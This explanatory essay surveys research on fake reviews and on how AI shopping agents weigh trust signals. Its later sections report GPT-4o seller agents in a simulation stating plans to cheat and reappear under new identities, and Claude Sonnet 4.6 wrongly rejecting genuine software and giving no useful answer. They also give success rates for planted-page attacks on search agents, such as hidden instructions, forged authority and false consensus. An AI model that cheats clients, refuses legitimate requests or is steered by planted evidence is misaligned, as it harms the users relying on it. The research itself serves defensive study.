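In 2011 anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to estimate faking without deciding whether any particular review was fake. They collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in American cities, 350,485 from TripAdvisor and 123,569 from Expedia. The average hotel scored 3.52 on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia.

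That gap alone proves little, since the two sites may attract different travellers. Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap was wider where hotels had more reason to cheat. A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel with the same owner, so a company in the sample that owned 41 hotels had far more to lose than a family with one. When TripAdvisor learned that an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland had solicited positive reviews, it put a red warning badge on the hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group.

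The results fit this reasoning. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews in total. A hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, and the average hotel had 30 one- and two-star reviews. These are differences between types of hotel, so they do not show how much faking the large chains did.

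The estimates assume that users of the two sites feel the same way about small independent hotels. If TripAdvisor's users liked these hotels more, that could explain the extra praise, but it would not easily explain the extra complaints about neighboring hotels.

Expedia's rule that reviewers must have booked through the site helps deter fake reviews because a booking leaves a card payment that can identify the reviewer. The price of the room is a weaker deterrent, since an owner who books their own room gets most of the money back. TripAdvisor had no such check, and in February 2012 Britain's advertising regulator told it to stop claiming that its reviews were honest, real or trusted.

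### Restaurants on Yelp

Yelp uses an algorithm to filter out suspicious reviews of local businesses. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the filtered reviews as a stand-in for fakes. About 16 per cent of restaurant reviews had been filtered, and these were more extreme than the rest, in both directions. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, while chains had less of it. Restaurants facing more competition had more suspicious criticism.

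A filter is an imperfect measure of fake reviews, because it catches some honest ones and misses the most convincing fakes. If the algorithm were harsher on little-known restaurants, that alone would produce part of this pattern. So Luca and Zervas also studied businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

### Reviews for sale on Facebook

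Sellers on Amazon got round the purchase requirement by paying real customers for reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where this happens. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on a typical day, each averaging 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day.

A sale works as follows:

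1. The seller posts a picture of the product in the group, and an interested member replies by private message.
2. The member finds the product on Amazon by searching for keywords, because a direct link might alert Amazon, and pays the full price.
3. The member waits about ten days and posts a detailed five-star review, often with photos.
4. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. About 15 per cent of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24.

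Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label on a review shows that somebody bought the product, but not who ended up paying for it.

The seller's main cost is the product. Suppose a $25 charger costs $8 to make and deliver, and Amazon takes a 15 per cent commission of $3.75. The seller receives $21.25 from Amazon and refunds the reviewer $25, so each fake review costs $11.75 including the charger. The 15 fake reviews that take a new charger from 3.8 to 4.3 stars would cost about $176.

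Sherry He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. In the weeks after sellers started buying them, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and average ratings rose. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but sales rank was still higher more than four weeks later. When sellers stopped buying reviews, sales dropped.

The sellers might have raised sales by cutting prices or advertising at the same time. To separate these effects, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period behaved like the other sellers who bought them, but their products got no boost in ratings, so these products served as a comparison group. The products that kept their fake reviews sold significantly better.

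Evidence from Amazon goes against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could do good. They reason that a new product with no reviews has trouble finding buyers even if it is excellent. If good sellers gain more from early attention than bad ones, they will buy more fakes, and the fakes will point buyers towards good products, much as costly education points employers towards able workers in Spence's model. But after sellers on Amazon stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, including for new products, and these reviews focused on poor quality. Buyers who expected 4.8 stars may have marked an average product down harshly, but the fakes would still have misled them.

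Whether businesses fake praise for themselves or criticism of their rivals depends on the market. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) found that Amazon sellers bought only positive reviews. A hotel with one nearby rival can gain from posting fake negative reviews of it, but a seller with hundreds of rivals gains little from hurting one.

### When tolerance becomes capture

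In all three studies, the sellers were manipulating the platform. This becomes capture if the platform allows the fake feedback because it profits from it.

Platforms earn money from fake reviews. In the charger example, Amazon collects $3.75 on each purchase made for a fake review, and more when the higher rating attracts real buyers. He and colleagues point out that a platform can gain this way, although it also needs shoppers to trust its reviews. Facebook also earned money from the trade. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) found that 75 per cent of the paid reviewers interviewed had discovered the business through targeted adverts on Facebook.

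Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, and the deletions seemed well targeted, but they came more than 100 days late on average, long after the boost in ratings had passed. The bulk deletion suggests that Amazon could act faster, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that Amazon slowed down again for the money. A stricter filter also removes more honest reviews, and Amazon might accept the delay just to avoid customer complaints.

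A platform can also charge sellers for tools that affect the sellers' ratings. Suppose a review site sells shops a program that emails customers asking for reviews. Of a shop's last 100 customers, 80 would give five stars and 20 would give one, an average of 4.2. If the program lets the shop leave out 15 of the one-star customers because they asked for a refund, the average rises to 405 ÷ 85, or about 4.8, without any fake reviews. This is gaming if the site's managers don't know that shops use the program this way, but it becomes capture if they know and keep selling it because shops would otherwise cancel. In that case the shop is paying for its grade much as a bond issuer does.

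### The American rule on fake reviews

In August 2024 the FTC issued a rule on consumer reviews, which took effect on 21 October. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it bans fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders and their relatives, paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and suppressing negative reviews. It also covers review sites that a company secretly controls. The rule generally does not make a platform liable just for hosting other people's reviews, so it reaches sellers more easily than marketplaces.

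Each violation can cost up to $53,088. If every review counts as one violation, the penalty for the seller's 15 fakes could reach $796,320. If the seller expected to make $1,900 from them, a 1 in 400 chance of that penalty would be enough to make faking them unprofitable on average.

The chance has probably been lower than that for most sellers. The first public enforcement came on 22 December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (Crowell & Moring, *Keeping it Real*, 2025). The companies had to stop any forbidden practices and confirm in writing what they had done.

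Lawsuits and settlements followed in 2026. The makers of TruHeight, a supplement they said helped children grow taller, agreed to a proposed order in a case that included allegations of fake reviews by employees and rewards for five-star reviews, according to Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars*. On 11 May the Department of Justice (2026) and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which the FTC says has used scores of invented business names since at least 2018. The complaint alleges that the company posed as local firms and wrote five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones.

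On 24 November Newsroom America (2026) reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that included suppressing negative reviews. The settlement also covered late deliveries and misleading statements about supply chains, so the total is a poor guide to what hiding reviews alone would cost a company.

### Reviews written by language models

The FTC has been more lenient with Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews. It acted against the company in 2024, and they agreed to an order. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case on its own initiative and cancelled the order, which DLA Piper (2025) called an exceptionally rare move. A business that posts a fake review still breaks the 2024 rule, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

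Language models make the text of a fake review almost free to produce. This matters most on sites where anyone can post, because writing the review was most of the work there. On Amazon, sellers mostly paid for the product and for a customer account with a believable history, which a language model doesn't provide.

AI also makes it harder to spot fakes by their wording. In an early study, researchers hired people to write fake hotel reviews and found that genuine reviews were more specific about the layout of the rooms. Mayzlin and colleagues objected that the hired writers had never visited the hotels, whereas a hotel's own employee would know the layout. A language model that has been given a description of the rooms can also include these details. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) used machine-written restaurant reviews to train a detector, but the models that wrote them are several generations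 older than those of December 2026. Estimates of how many reviews are machine-written depend on detectors like this one, so they probably miss many of the newest fakes.

### When agents trade with agents

AI agents have begun to sell services such as data and computing work to one another, and their developers are building rating systems for them. One is ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It gives each agent an identity, and clients can attach public feedback to it. Anyone can create one, and nothing ties it to a person or company that a court could hold responsible.

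*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models what a selling agent does in such a market. The agent's reputation has a level (the average score) and a maturity (the amount of evidence behind that score), and both bring in business. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, or keep part of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again with little or no reputation.

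Their numerical examples use a fee of 6 per cent and assume that a cheat can keep 70 per cent. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 per period and values each period's income at 95 per cent of the previous period's. Honest work forever is worth 60 ÷ 0.05 = $1,200, while cheating once brings $700. But if a new identity could win the same business immediately, the agent could take $700 every period instead of $60. A bad record would not deter it, because the record would belong to a name it no longer uses.

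The time a cheating agent needs to rebuild its reputation protects clients. In a simplified version of the model, suppose the agent takes a new identity after cheating, gets no business for n periods, then regains all of it and cheats again each time. Cheating is then worth 700 ÷ (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹). That is about $1,203 with a wait of 16 periods, slightly more than honesty is worth, and about $1,161 with a wait of 17, which is less. An agent that can create identities for almost nothing can also use them to review its newest one, which shortens the wait. Gatta and colleagues mention this manipulation but leave it out of their model.

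A good reputation doesn't always make an agent safer. For example, if an agent values each period's income at only 90 per cent of the previous period's, honest work is worth $600 to it, which is less than the $700 it could steal. Both sums grow in proportion to the business it handles, so as a better reputation brings in more business, the agent has more to gain from cheating.

Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing a cheat to start again generally deters more than letting it continue under its old name with a lower score. One bad report barely changes the average of a long record. For example, an agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 4.9 still averages about 4.9 after a one-star rating.

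A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can help, as long as it costs honest agents little to hold. In the 90 per cent case, suppose the agent must deposit $200, which costs it $4 a period because it can't use the money elsewhere. Cheating now nets $500, and honest work is worth $56 ÷ 0.10 = $560. If the deposit cost $11 a period, honest work would be worth only $490 and the agent would still cheat.

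### Warrants that buyers can challenge

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar deposit in a simulated shop. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as a high-quality one made $6, instead of the $4 from honestly selling a high-quality one, and the buyer lost $4.

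In one version of the market buyers could only rate sellers up or down. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 behind a claim of high quality. A buyer who suspected a false claim could challenge it for $1. If the claim was false, the buyer received the deposit and the seller ended up $2 worse off. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8p on average, so it pays less than honesty once p is above a quarter. The averages over five runs were:

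| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely described products | 46 | 14 |

Warrants cut the share of false sales from about 13 to 3 per cent. The test put ratings at a disadvantage, though, because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, and sellers never lost a sale over a bad rating. Under these rules a seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time, but the GPT-4o sellers cheated far less often. It is uncertain whether newer models would cheat as little.

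Before they acted, the sellers answered questions about their plans. In the market with ratings only, all of them showed an intention to cheat near the end, when they would no longer need a good reputation, and 63 per cent showed an intention to return under a new identity. People behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before sellers left the site.

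Warrants worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war. Sellers made an average of 8.0 false sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Under two other kinds of financial pressure, warrants reduced false sales to one or none.

A warrant still works when sellers can easily create new identities, because the seller must deposit money before the sale, and again under any new name. But someone must decide whether a claim was false. In the simulation, the software had the true quality of every product on record, so a justified challenge always succeeded. A real charger that overheats after four months would need a laboratory test, and the seller's deposit would have to stay locked up until then. ERC-8183, a related proposal from February 2026, gives such decisions to an "evaluator", who either releases a client's payment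 to the provider or returns it to the client. If providers could choose their evaluators, they would have the same reason to pick a lenient one as bond issuers have when they choose a rating agency.

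## How AI agents respond to trust signals in experiments

The AI buyers in the warrant experiment could afford everything on offer, so the experiment could not show which signals sway an agent that has to choose. In other experiments, researchers make an agent choose among several products, sources or claims, vary one signal, and count how often the choice changes. The count shows how much weight the agent gives the signal. Whether the signal deserves that weight depends on its likelihood ratio, which most of these experiments can't measure because they have no good or bad sellers.

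### Badges in a mock shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports experiments from August and September 2025 in a mock online shop called ACES. In each trial, an agent saw a screenshot of eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes or office lamps, and had to buy one for a user with no particular requirements. Software shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and review counts between trials. It also put an "Overall Pick" badge on one randomly chosen product, and "Sponsored" or low-stock tags on others.

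Each model made nearly 4,000 choices. A conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choices among several options, then estimated how much each feature multiplied a product's odds of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge multiplied them by about 2.89. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises the odds to 2.89 to 9, a chance of 24.3 per cent. The researchers also ran a version without screenshots, in which the agent received the products as a plain list in JSON, the data format that shopping feeds often use. For a product that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance, the results were:

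| Tag and format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick, screenshot | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Overall Pick, JSON list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Sponsored, screenshot | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Sponsored, JSON list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

The software assigned badges at random, so products with a badge were no better on average than the others. The lift therefore measures the effect of the label itself on the models' choices. Favoring badged products is not necessarily a mistake, since the agents could not detect that the badges were random, and a real platform's picks may well be better than average. But the effect was large. Claude Sonnet 4 would have been as likely to choose a charger with the badge at about $48 as the same charger without it at $25. The equivalent price was about $41 for GPT-4.1 and about $59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

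The Sponsored tag made a product less likely to be chosen in every case, although the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the JSON list was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product when it was at the top of the JSON list as when it was at the bottom. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect. A platform that can't put a badge on a favoured seller's product can still list it first, and the user will see no label.

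The Overall Pick badge had much less effect in a version of the screenshot test whose instructions added that the user was price sensitive and that position should not count. The effect nearly disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.3, down from about 9. Without these instructions, the models seem to have relied on the platform's recommendation partly because the user had not stated a preference.

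### Sentences that a seller can add

ACES had no human shoppers for comparison, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people. It introduced ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them. More than 80,000 experiments with 17 models in a realistic web shop varied the order of products, prices, ratings and short persuasive texts known as nudges, which appealed to authority, popularity or scarcity, or offered an incentive. The nudges shifted the agents' choices even when the products were otherwise identical, and the agents responded far more strongly than people did. Agents also treated a user's stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a strict rule, which fits the result from ACES.

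The comparison does not show that people shop better than AI agents. The data would not distinguish someone who skims past a nudge from someone who recognizes it and ignores it, and a shopper who pays little attention to a fake rating may pay little attention to a genuine one too.

To find out what such a sentence is worth in money, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two products with the same price, rating and specifications. They added one sentence to one product's description, then raised its price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The audit took 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. For headphones, the models tolerated these price increases:

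| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

If the result carried over to a $25 charger, a claim of expert approval would be worth about $5 to a seller whose customers used GPT-4o, and 40 cents if they used Claude Sonnet. In a real shop, the seller writes the claim and it could be false. GPT-4o gave less weight to a claim that didn't make sense. When the coffee machine's listing said that audio experts recommended it, the claim was worth only 1.9 per cent of the price, against 21.6 per cent when it named relevant experts. But a dishonest seller can easily name the right kind of expert.

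Counting choices only at equal prices would have hidden these differences. GPT-4o picked the product with low stock in 95 per cent of trials when prices were equal, but stopped picking it once it cost slightly more. Claude Sonnet's low figures are also easy to misread, because it usually preferred the product with the expert recommendation at equal prices but was very sensitive to price. Price is an obvious way to choose between two nearly identical products, so the same sentence might have more effect in a shop with eight different chargers. The paper dates from October 2026, but most of the models in it are much older.

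### Which sites models prefer

Agents also judge an item by its source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product listings with the same content but different named sources. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models had strong preferences between sources and mostly agreed with one another.

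Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 per cent when it was computer vision.

Khan and colleagues then replaced the sources' names with credentials that have an obvious order. The models consistently favoured journals and conferences with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. They were inconsistent about news outlets' followers and age. Some preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer when asked directly, but more when it chose between stories. Models also often gave different weight to an outlet's age and its founding year, though the two carry the same information. A model could reasonably ignore followers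 because they are easy to buy, but switching between favouring more and favouring fewer only adds noise to its choices.

The models usually recognised an outlet under several names if the names looked alike. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53 per cent when it saw the service's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on appearance, a weakness that the second "Stripe, Inc" exposed in people.

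Real search results rarely have identical content, so Song, Park and colleagues let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers (*Source Preference in the Wild*, October 2026). The study used 4,822 requests and included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing where the item came from. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements. They also reran each list of results in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position.

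All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three areas. Every model favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided its rival Expedia. GPT-5.6 Luna was 24 percentage points more likely to select an item from Walmart than a comparable item from an average site. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 11 points.

A preferred site could make up for a worse product. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. The model typically chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a site the model avoided. The figure was 2 per cent when the sites were swapped and 19 per cent when both sites were neutral.

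Hiding the site's name weakened the preference, so the name was part of the cause. Items also did better in every model and area when the researchers relabelled them with a preferred site's name instead of a disfavoured one. Some of this could be reasonable, because the judging model saw only a title and a short extract, and a site's name may indicate something about refunds or delivery that the extract leaves out. Song and colleagues found that models relied more on their preconceptions about a site when information was missing, and that supplying the information reduced the preference. An honest but unknown shop might therefore gain a lot by providing those details.

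Attention to the source can also protect an agent. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five small open models rate the authority of websites and compared the ratings with PageRank, Google's old score based on links from other important pages. They also wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and collected web pages of mixed authority for each. Keeping only the sources that a model rated highest led to far more correct answers.

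The models' ratings matched PageRank fairly well, though PageRank measures links and a popular site can be wrong. When the models rated sites in lists, their ratings matched PageRank more closely if they saw only the domain name than if they also saw the page's text. For Qwen3-32B, adding the text lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63. A page's owner can make its text sound authoritative more easily than they can change who links to the site.

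### Citations and tool results

A citation can serve as a trust signal for a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They presented each claim both without a citation and with a real or invented one that gave an author, a publication and a year. Another model graded the answers, and its grades mostly agreed with those of human checkers.

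An invented citation made false claims more persuasive to three of the models, raising their error rates by up to 4.6 percentage points. It lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points, and DeepSeek V3.2's hardly changed. On true claims, an invented citation raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 points. GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 17.6 to 37.3 per cent.

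These results make sense if a doubtful citation makes some models warier of any claim it accompanies, so that they reject more true claims as well as more false ones. Someone could then discredit a true claim by attaching a bad reference to it, just as they could discredit a genuine photo by adding an AI mark.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the models were not simply spotting fakes. Many real citations may have looked suspicious, since half of all the citations came from a different field than the claim. Even with no citation, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 32 per cent of true claims wrong, which suggests that the questions or the marking penalised cautious answers.

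Journal prestige made almost no difference in Khurana and colleagues' experiment, although the models Khan and colleagues tested consistently favoured a higher h5-index. This may be because Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between two sources, while Khurana and colleagues showed them one at a time, with nothing to compare it to.

A claim might also seem more reliable if it arrives as a database record. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer has an expensive plan and saves the guess as a note. When a later session looks up the customer, it receives the unchecked note in the format of a search result. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this idea on Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to give the code assigned to an item or abstain. The conversation contained a code that was usually false, and the model could not check it.

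Claude Opus 5 gave a false code as its answer in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, but in none of 22 trials when it appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant. In a repeat four days later, the model gave the code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and again in none with the assistant's statement. The instructions may explain the difference, because they told the model to retrieve a record and only the tool result was a record.

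Bronder therefore ran a third test, instructing Claude Opus 5 in advance to inspect both a tool result and a record in ordinary text. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. In this test, the tool format did not make the model more likely to accept the claim. The model was probably responding to instructions that presented the record as something to use.

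Bronder also tried labeling the tool result as unchecked. The model still gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials, one more than without the label. It abstained in 18 of 36 trials overall, up from 11, but most of the extra abstentions came when the code was correct. The model could not have known which codes were correct, so that pattern is luck, and even the overall increase is small enough to be chance.

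In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 had a tool that could verify the code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and made no mistakes. Being able to check the claim appears to have helped much more than a warning about it, though this was one model on an artificial task, and agents in real jobs usually have other evidence to go on.

### Planted pages in search results

Most of these experiments had no attacker, but *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone plants web pages to make an agent recommend a particular product or service. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended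 what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions for the agent | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text posing as evidence | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Search summary that doesn't match the page | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority: a page that looks institutional | 14.2% | 0% | 0% | 27.3% |
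| False consensus: several pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Forged authority plus pages that cite it | 37.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Most models ignored instructions hidden in a page. They were much more vulnerable to pages that gave no instructions and only offered false evidence, leaving the model to draw the attacker's conclusion itself. In 15 per cent of the failed attacks that used a chain of citations, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim, though it did not recommend the product.

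Chen and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages. False consensus worked 39 per cent of the time with one page, 55 per cent with two different pages and 77 per cent with three. Repeating one forged institutional page made almost no difference, and neither did the planted pages' position in the results.

Agreement between independent sources is good evidence. Suppose a favourable page is three times as likely to exist for a good product as for a bad one. Three independent pages then have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If one person wrote all three, the second and third add almost nothing, and the ratio stays near 3. Gemini 3 Flash discounted exact copies but apparently took differences in appearance as a sign of independence.

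The two models most resistant to planted pages seemed to work differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it already knew. Relying on prior knowledge would protect it from planted pages but would be less useful for a product newer than its training data.

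Adding an instruction to examine and compare sources reduced the success of attacks on all three models the researchers tried it with. The rate fell from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent on MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. The software around a model also mattered, so a developer can't assume that a model will be as safe in one product as in another. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly its default settings. Attacks became less successful overall on two of them, but the success rate of forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash.

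The success rates assume that the attacker has got the pages into the search results, which is often the hard part. If attackers managed this for one question in fifty, an attack with a 25 per cent success rate would corrupt one answer in 200. GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, so its own score of 0.8 per cent should be read with some caution. The judging seems sound, though, since Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all the verdicts in a sample. A retest with pages that a Claude model had rewritten showed similar patterns.

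### Rejecting genuine software

An agent that never recommended anything would resist every attack in SearchGEO, and the main test did not count genuine products that a model wrongly rejected. Chen and colleagues examined wrong rejections in a smaller test by asking about skills (add-ons that let an agent do new jobs) for ten sensitive tasks in OpenClaw.

With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave a useful answer every time. The researchers then planted pages that praised an invented skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten and supplied the command to install it. In these cases, a user could not have learned from either model whether a skill was genuine.

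GPT-5.4 mini's trust extended beyond OpenClaw. In a test of false consensus across three skill systems, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's suspicion was narrower. When the results were clean, it wrongly rejected none of three requests about Hermes Agent, another assistant, and none of eight about ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks to involve only reading information, it stopped dismissing the software but still gave no useful answer in three of them. It seems to have reacted to both the task's risk and something about OpenClaw itself. Perhaps it had seen little about OpenClaw in training, but the test did not examine that.

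The numbers are small, but honest developers could lose a lot. If 95 of every 100 skills are genuine, an agent that rejects them all blocks 95 good ones to stop 5 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if installing a bad skill does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. This might be true of a skill that can move money, but it is almost certainly not true of one that summarises flight prices.

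### Newer models and live shops

The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, all older or smaller than the strongest models of December 2026. Results across successive models are mixed. A later summary of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview again reports that platform badges help a product and sponsored tags hurt it. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted attacks slightly better overall than Gemini 3 Flash, but chains of citations misled it more often, in 75 per cent of cases compared with 66. Song and colleagues found that newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences between sites than older ones.

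Even a small model update can change what an AI agent buys. During the ACES experiments, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. The mock shop's products stayed the same, but one product's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points. Measurements of how much weight an agent gives a trust signal may therefore be out of date within a month.

Sellers in a live market would also respond. In another ACES experiment, GPT-4.1 acted as a seller's assistant and rewrote one product's title after seeing the sales figures, under instructions not to invent features. The new title made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying model, but in the rest it often helped a lot. One mouse pad gained 21.8 percentage points of market share when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. Only one seller could change its title, and only once. In a real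 shop, every rival could keep rewriting, so the gains might partly cancel out.

Random assignment makes the ACES results convincing, but it also removes the link between a badge and the quality of the product. Real sellers earn badges, buy them or fake the figures behind them. In the mock shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay more than twice as much for a product with an Overall Pick badge, but the experiment can't show whether the user would be happier with that product. To find out, researchers would need to compare returns and complaints for products that agents bought with and without the badge, and the platforms hold those records.

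## How an AI agent should weight a trust signal

The mock shops show how much weight agents give a signal, but not how much they should give it. A developer can have an agent treat the signal as a pass-or-fail requirement for sellers, treat it as evidence that shifts the odds, ignore it, or check the underlying fact. Each policy suits some signals, and an agent that applied one policy to every signal would do badly.

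### Four policies

A gate is a fixed rule, such as "buy only from sellers with the badge" or "never pay on a site whose certificate is invalid". Gates take little compute, users can understand them, and persuasive text on a product page doesn't change them. They work best when failing the check is nearly conclusive evidence against a seller. An honest shop hardly ever presents a certificate for somebody else's domain, so an agent loses almost nothing by refusing to pay there. The platform's badge makes a poor gate because, among the 1,000 sellers in the earlier example, a badge-only rule rejects 90 of the 900 good ones and admits 30 of the 100 bad ones.

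A cheat who knows the threshold also knows exactly how much to fake. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments, cites measurements of the live ERC-8004 registries, where AI agents collect public ratings. If a reader trusts any agent that scores 90 or more, a single top rating lifts the median rated agent to that score on every blockchain measured. A threshold may also not mean the same thing for two agents, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (2026) found that ratings with identical labels can use incompatible scales. In finance, the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) blamed thresholds in regulations and contracts for "cliff effects", in which one downgrade pushes many investors to act at once.

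Under the evidence policy, the agent multiplies its odds that a seller is good by the signal's likelihood ratio, so a good seller without a badge can make up for it in other ways. Estimating these ratios requires records of returns and complaints, which platforms hold, so most agents will have to guess. A ratio can also fall once bad sellers learn that agents use the signal. An attacker can exploit small errors in the ratios by supplying many signals. Ten worthless signals, each with a guessed ratio of 1.2, would together multiply the agent's odds by about 6.

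An agent should ignore a signal that good and bad sellers show equally often, such as a 4.8-star rating that anyone can type into a page's markup. If enough agents ignore it, sellers also lose their reason to fake it. But an agent that ignores every signal will probably fall back on names it knows from training, which shuts out new shops. Even a claim that proves nothing on its own can expose a lie if it contradicts another claim on the page.

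An agent that can check a claim directly doesn't have to rely on the certifier. When Claude Opus 5 had a tool that could verify a doubtful code, it made no mistakes. But checks take time and money, and no check before the sale can show whether one particular charger will overheat after four months. Many checks also rely on another certifier. An agent that reads a laboratory's report has not tested the charger and is trusting the laboratory instead of the platform, though the laboratory may well be more reliable.

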